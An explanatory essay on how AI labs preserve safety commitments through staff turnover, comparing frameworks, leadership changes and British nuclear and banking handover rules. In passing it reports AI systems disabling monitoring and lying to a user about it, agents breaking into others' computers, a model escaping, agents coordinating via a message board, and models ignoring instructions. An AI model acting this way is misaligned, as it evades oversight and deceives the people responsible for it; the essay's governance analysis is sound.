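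One possible explanation is that most of them agreed with Karnofsky. Another is turnover in the broad sense, because at least 82% of the people who worked at Anthropic in September 2026 had joined after version 2.0 came out. They couldn't feel, as someone who joined in 2023 might, that the company had broken its original promise to them. The change doesn't seem to have hurt recruitment much either. Coxon moved to Anthropic three months after version 3.0, partly because of the company's reputation for safety.

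This history is strong evidence that committed staff and loyal founders aren't enough to preserve a promise to stop even if rivals don't. Anthropic openly changed its promise before it could force the company to stop, which fits the view that competition decides such questions. OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's staff may still have some influence. Without them, the company might have narrowed its security standard further or never agreed to publish risk reports.

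### Shares and stock-market listings

Shares give lab employees a reason to want their company to grow quickly, but they can discourage resigning in protest much more than arguing for a delay. Suppose an employee has $5 million in shares, of which $2 million hasn't vested. If she persuades the lab to delay a model and the share price drops by 1%, she loses $50,000. If she resigns over a rushed launch, she loses the $2 million that hasn't vested.

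A stock-market listing makes it easier for employees to resign on principle, because they can then sell their shares. A wave of resignations at Anthropic in 2027, after its listing in November 2026, might mean that staff had become more worried or only that they could now afford to leave.

Some employees speak out despite the money they could lose. Drake Thomas, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance that humanity survives, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). He wrote this shortly before the listing, when it could have cost him a lot of money. But the trade he described was hypothetical. Employees usually face a much less certain choice, such as whether to give up $2 million when resigning might change nothing.

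A stock market listing also affects executives. Investors may punish a company that delays a model, and Reuters notes that federal safety rules could reduce profits if they slow releases. But a serious accident would also hurt the share price. Losing researchers is bad for business too, and the OpenAI investor who spoke to Curi thought chief executives had to take safety seriously for that reason. Shareholders may therefore support a safety commitment while it helps the company recruit and oppose it once it costs more than the researchers are worth.

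### Public policy and the labs' own models

Giving in to staff on public policy costs a lab much less than giving in on its own models. Brockman's cancelled donation was less than 0.1% of his stake in OpenAI, which is worth nearly $30 billion. An audit law is easier for a lab to support because it puts the same burden on competitors, whereas a lab that delays its flagship model bears the whole cost while its rivals keep selling theirs. Staff should therefore have more success with policy, even if they care more about what the lab builds.

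In a 2025 paper, Balesni, Korbak, Wang and researchers from several labs called for companies to keep models' written reasoning available for inspection. IT之家 reported that in the summer of 2026 labs began discussing models that think for longer but write down less of their reasoning, and that Balesni objected inside OpenAI. By September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI later disclosed two cases in which its models had disabled monitoring systems, and in one of them Astra reportedly lied to the user about it, according to The Hans India. OpenAI says it agrees with the researchers that models should stay open to monitoring, but that this requires a commitment from the whole industry.

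Staff came closer to getting what they wanted on a pause. In September workers urged their executives to stop developing more capable models until they had better safeguards. OpenAI did suspend training of its most advanced models, but its agents had just broken into other people's computers, so it had good reasons to stop anyway. It resumed in early October after fixing security flaws in its systems, without waiting for the broader safeguards that many employees had asked for.

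It is similarly unclear whether staff concerns led OpenAI to decide against releasing a new version of Astra. Researchers had raised concerns, but OpenAI also found that the model was unreliable and often ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. Those faults would have displeased customers, so the company also had a commercial reason not to release it. The company still had a product to sell, as it released a cheaper model instead at its developer conference on 29 September.

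Staff influence is hardest to see in how OpenAI organises its safety work. Around the time of the July letter, in which more than a thousand lab employees asked for better ways to control AI's progress, OpenAI spread the Preparedness team's duties across other groups. According to CTech, Brockman said this would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". No public evidence shows whether the letter's signers at OpenAI supported the change, opposed it or had any say in it.

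Any leverage staff have may shrink as AI takes over more of their work. A researcher who had recently left a top lab told CNN that self-improving AI could substantially reduce employees' bargaining power because models could replace many of them, Slashdot reported. If a lab can replace a departing researcher with computing power it already has, it loses little when she leaves and has little reason to keep a promise in order to retain her. Employees who expect this have a good reason to use their influence now to push for laws and outside auditors, which could still constrain a lab after it stops needing those employees.

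## Practices that preserve commitments when people leave

When someone who has defended a safety commitment leaves a lab, the lab can keep some of what she knew. Facts are the easiest to keep, because the lab can write down what it promised, which tests it ran and the results. It can also write down its reasons, though people in a hurry often don't. Judgement is harder to pass on, and a written record can't preserve the trust that makes a chief executive listen to a particular person.

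A lab can also make sure that several people know why each rule exists. Suppose that each of them has an 18% chance of leaving in a given year, the earlier estimate for OpenAI. If only one person knows the reason for a rule, there is a 45% chance that nobody at the lab will know it in three years. The chance falls to 9% with three people and about 2% with five. These figures hold only if people leave independently of one another. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI together, and the company dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang together, so it would be wise to choose people from different teams.

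### Frameworks and their missing reasons

Labs put many of their promises in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Phrases like "may consider" scored lower than firm promises. One researcher first scored each criterion, and two others reviewed all the scores.

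Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing version of every item would have scored 54%, so most of them could do much better without inventing anything. (The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped one of the 12, the Emirati company G42, to write its framework. G42 came third.)

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic scored 50% for compulsory information security training, and xAI scored 50% for saying it might survey its employees about future developments in AI. A survey that may never happen is weak evidence of a good culture. The scores don't rank how staff behave, because Stelling and colleagues graded only the published text. They note that xAI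 released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising to share its evaluation results.

The low scores still matter for turnover. If a framework doesn't cover how staff should handle a worrying result, a new engineer has to learn what to do from her colleagues, and at a fast-growing lab most of them are new too.

Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. In the next version it removed the example and the dates, and replaced the names of three internal review councils with "appropriate governance function". Neither company published a clear justification, so Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something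 or lowered their standards. Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause alone.

A rule is easy to rewrite when nobody recorded the reasons for it, because its drawbacks are more obvious than its benefits. Suppose a lab requires two weeks of testing before a launch. Everyone can see the delay, but the accident the tests are meant to prevent hasn't happened, and the person who feared it may have left. If she wrote down that an earlier one-week test had missed a dangerous ability, anyone who wants to shorten the period has to explain why that wouldn't happen again. If she didn't, someone has to work out the case for the rule again, probably with a launch date approaching.

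OpenAI's Preparedness Framework shows how a commitment can drop out between versions. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI admitted that its list of risks was almost certainly incomplete and included a workstream to look for new kinds. Stelling and colleagues found no such process in the version they graded. When OpenAI published the second version in April 2025, its former safety researcher Steven Adler noticed that the company had also dropped a promise to test models specially trained to do better in risky fields such as bioengineering, Obsolete reported. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The people rewriting it need to know whether their predecessors rejected these promises or just lost track of them.

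California has required some of this explanation since January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. A large lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A bland paragraph can satisfy this requirement, but it still gives later employees something to check.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. A safety case has to include its reasoning, so a successor can see which assumption has failed when a new model behaves differently. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they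 are for aircraft or reactors.

### Building a rule into software

A lab can also build a commitment into its tools, so that new engineers follow it even if they don't know about it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required a new monitoring system for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The system checks every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, Constantin reports.

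Software protects a commitment only where someone has switched it on. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because, according to Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Even where the monitor is on, if it finds nothing for two years, somebody will suggest using that 20% for training instead, and staff who don't remember July 2026 may think that sensible. So even an automatic rule needs a written record of why it was adopted.

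### Who has led OpenAI's Preparedness work

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the documents and alerts. OpenAI has changed who does this for catastrophic risks several times:

- 2023: OpenAI announces the Preparedness team, led by Mądry, a professor at MIT.
- July 2024: OpenAI moves Mądry to other work. Candela takes over, and Tejal Patwardhan manages the team from day to day.
- Early 2025: the Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, takes charge of safety governance. Candela steps down in about March, and several teams share the preparedness work.
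- December 2025: OpenAI advertises for a head of preparedness, with base pay of up to $555,000.
- February 2026: Altman gives the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on a safety team at Anthropic, according to Tang (2026), in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*.
- August 2026: the Financial Times reports that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies it.

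OpenAI seems to have gone about ten months without a named head of preparedness. Agarwal had been at the company for five years and was deciding which safeguards models needed, so someone was responsible for the work. But the arrangement was hard to follow, even for people inside the company. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it.

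According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*, Scandinaro had spent nine months at Anthropic after almost three years at Google DeepMind, where he worked on training data for Gemini. He could compare OpenAI's methods with those of two rivals, which none of its veterans could easily do, but he couldn't remember why OpenAI had chosen its thresholds. He had been at OpenAI for less than six months when the structure reportedly changed again.

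*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's denial, in which the company said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI didn't mention Scandinaro. In both accounts, senior staff in different teams now handle different risks. This could work well if Jain can combine their findings, since specialists may understand each risk better than one general team would.

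Giving a successor the same title doesn't give them the same influence. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". Committees have the same problem when their members leave. OpenAI put five of its technical and security leaders on its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and by April 2025 only two were still in the same or similar jobs.

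### What nuclear operators and banks must do

British nuclear operators have less freedom than OpenAI to reorganise their safety staff. Licence Condition 36 requires each operator to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets out the full condition in *LC 36*, its April 2026 guide for inspectors. The operator must classify each change by how much it matters for safety and document why it is safe. ONR can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs ONR's consent to resume.

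The operator has to know what it would be losing, so ONR expects it to keep a "nuclear baseline". ONR's *Organisational change* (2024) defines this as a demonstration that the operator's structure, staffing and skills are good enough to manage nuclear safety. The baseline should cover every post that could affect safety, even indirectly or after a delay. An operator that uses contractors must also keep enough expertise of its own to specify their work and judge the results.

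ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", making a large change through a series of small ones that each look harmless. It also tells them to check changes to the board, where losing one person's knowledge can matter a great deal.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has a handover rule that deals more directly with what one person tells the next. The rule covers banks, larger insurers and certain other firms, according to the FCA's *SYSC 25 Senior managers and certification regime*. When a senior manager starts a job, the firm must take all reasonable steps to give her the information she could reasonably expect to need. The firm must also have a written policy for this and keep records of what it did.

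In *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, the guidance that accompanies the rule, the FCA asks for details of possible rule breaches and regulators' unresolved concerns. It wants the material to prioritise issues and include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The firm should take reasonable steps to get the predecessor's own opinions, perhaps in a signed handover certificate.

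A handover meeting wouldn't work for someone who dies or leaves suddenly. TISA's *SMCR Handover Procedures, Living Will* (2019), a note from a financial trade body, describes the usual solution, which is for managers to keep a "living will" that they update often with the state of each open problem. AI labs could do the same. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation until the company dismissed him, and nobody can expect a good handover meeting in those circumstances.

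### If a lab loses its head of safety

Heidecke's departure in July 2026 is a good test of what these rules would add. OpenAI reportedly planned to replace his role with an executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Under rules like the British ones, a lab in that position would have to do roughly the following:

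1. Look up the post in its baseline and list what the holder decides, what she needs to know and who could do the job tomorrow.
2. Show that any replacement, including a temporary one, is qualified. ONR deals with this mainly under a separate licence condition, because replacing one person isn't necessarily a change to the organisation.
3. Treat the merger of research and safety as a change in its own right. The lab would have to explain who will object when the research side wants to launch and the safety side doesn't, now that both answer to the same executive.
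4. Assess the change together with others happening at about the same time.
5. Get a handover note from the person leaving, with her opinions and a list of open problems.
6. Check some months later whether the new arrangement works as planned.

The fourth step might have made the most difference. Achiam also left in July, the reported changes to Preparedness came at the end of that month, and by mid-August the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI might have had a good reason for each change, but a regulator like ONR would have asked about their combined effect.

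A handover note from Heidecke could have helped with the Hugging Face attack only if the early warnings had reached him. If he knew about the message board that agents were using in May, it belonged near the top of the note. Otherwise, the note would have left it out, and his successor might have felt reassured.

A lab could voluntarily adopt nearly all of this except the power to halt a change, because it could always choose not to use that power on itself. The nearest substitute at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse management's decisions under the company's framework. Labs also reorganise constantly, and fully assessing every new reporting line would waste the time of the people who understand safety best. ONR's answer is to match the effort to the possible harm, and it expects organisations building new plants to keep changing as they grow.

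### What people can say after they leave

Former employees also remember part of a lab's history, and they can correct the company's account of it if they are free to speak. Brundage did this in the dispute over GPT-2, but OpenAI's old exit agreements could have prevented it. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within days the company dropped the terms and told most former employees that it would not hold them to their promises.

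In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked labs to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked labs not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed. This last request was the most controversial, because a company can't easily let each employee decide when its channels have failed.

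Anthropic has adopted part of this. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues graded, it promised not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the official in charge of it, and the company promised a way to take complaints about that official to the board. Anthropic scored 90% on this criterion. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate.

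Leavers in 2026 have spoken more freely. Coxon attacked OpenAI while he still owned its shares, which would have been reckless under the old terms, and Robinson criticised the company in a national magazine. But their criticism doesn't show what either man signed when he left. Ordinary confidentiality duties could still stop a leaver from publishing what matters most for a particular commitment, such as an early draft of a safety report.

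California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, protects some employees of frontier developers from being punished by their employer for reporting that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

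The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. It doesn't cover posts on social media or calls to a journalist. The law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a lab violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

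### Outsiders who keep the file

An outside evaluator can keep track of a lab's commitment after everyone who made it has left. For example, an assessor in 2026 might recommend that a monitoring system be able to shut down a training run automatically, and the lab might agree. Even if the assessor and the lab's head of safety have both left by 2027, a new assessor can find the recommendation in the file and ask to see the system work, without anyone at the lab having to remember it.

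Outsiders already use public documents to check whether labs have kept their commitments. Stelling and colleagues could show that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened some promises because they had scored the earlier versions against the same criteria. They couldn't see the drafts or the meetings in which staff decided on the changes, because an evaluator needs internal access for that.

Few labs promise an outside audit of whether they keep their commitments. None of the 12 companies committed to letting outside evaluators write their findings without interference. Anthropic promised that an independent party would review about once a year whether it had followed its procedures, but not whether they had worked. OpenAI's framework provided for outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not for an audit of whether OpenAI followed the framework as a whole. Its November 2026 agreements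 with embedded assessors go further, though the assessors can't read internal messages, where people often explain why they did something. OpenAI similarly limited an investigation by METR and Redwood Research to a single week in July.

Evaluators also lose staff, and they hire from the same pool of people as the labs. They also depend on someone at the lab who understands their findings. ONR requires operators to keep enough expertise to judge contractors' work, and that requirement would apply here too, because a lab that had lost its own safety experts might miss an alarming finding even in an excellent outside report.

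### When paperwork replaces judgement

These practices can be criticized for producing a lot of paperwork. Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which people carry out risk management as an end in itself, and they count much of today's auditing and documentation of AI models among the rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. Evidence can also mislead, as in their example from Boeing. The company argued to regulators that a new system on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. But the system differed in important ways on the new plane, and pilots weren't told about the differences before a series of fatal accidents.

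A lab could make the same mistake with a safety case. A new employee might copy last year's argument, change the model's name and get the right signatures. Because the file looks complete, she may worry less than if she had no document at all.

Regulators in older industries address this problem by checking staff as well as documents. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells inspectors to confirm that the person in a post can realistically do the job, not just that the post is filled. Inspectors ask board members, managers and ordinary workers what the arrangements mean, and look for a willingness to delay a programme if the organisation can't staff it safely. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks for opinions as well as facts so that a new manager knows what to worry about first.

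These texts describe what the regulators want, not how many accidents or scandals the rules have prevented. The comparison between NASA and the Navy's reactor programme, made after the Columbia disaster, is more encouraging because the Navy recorded the reasons for its technical requirements and taught people about past failures. Kroll and colleagues also see a role for records. They want organisations to be able to trace who is responsible for what, and they quote the aviation saying that "checklists are written in blood".

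A lab could easily test its records on a safety rule. It could ask someone who joined last month to read them all and make the best case for abolishing the rule. A veteran who helped write the rule would then reply. If the veteran's main argument isn't in the records, the lab should add it while she still works there.
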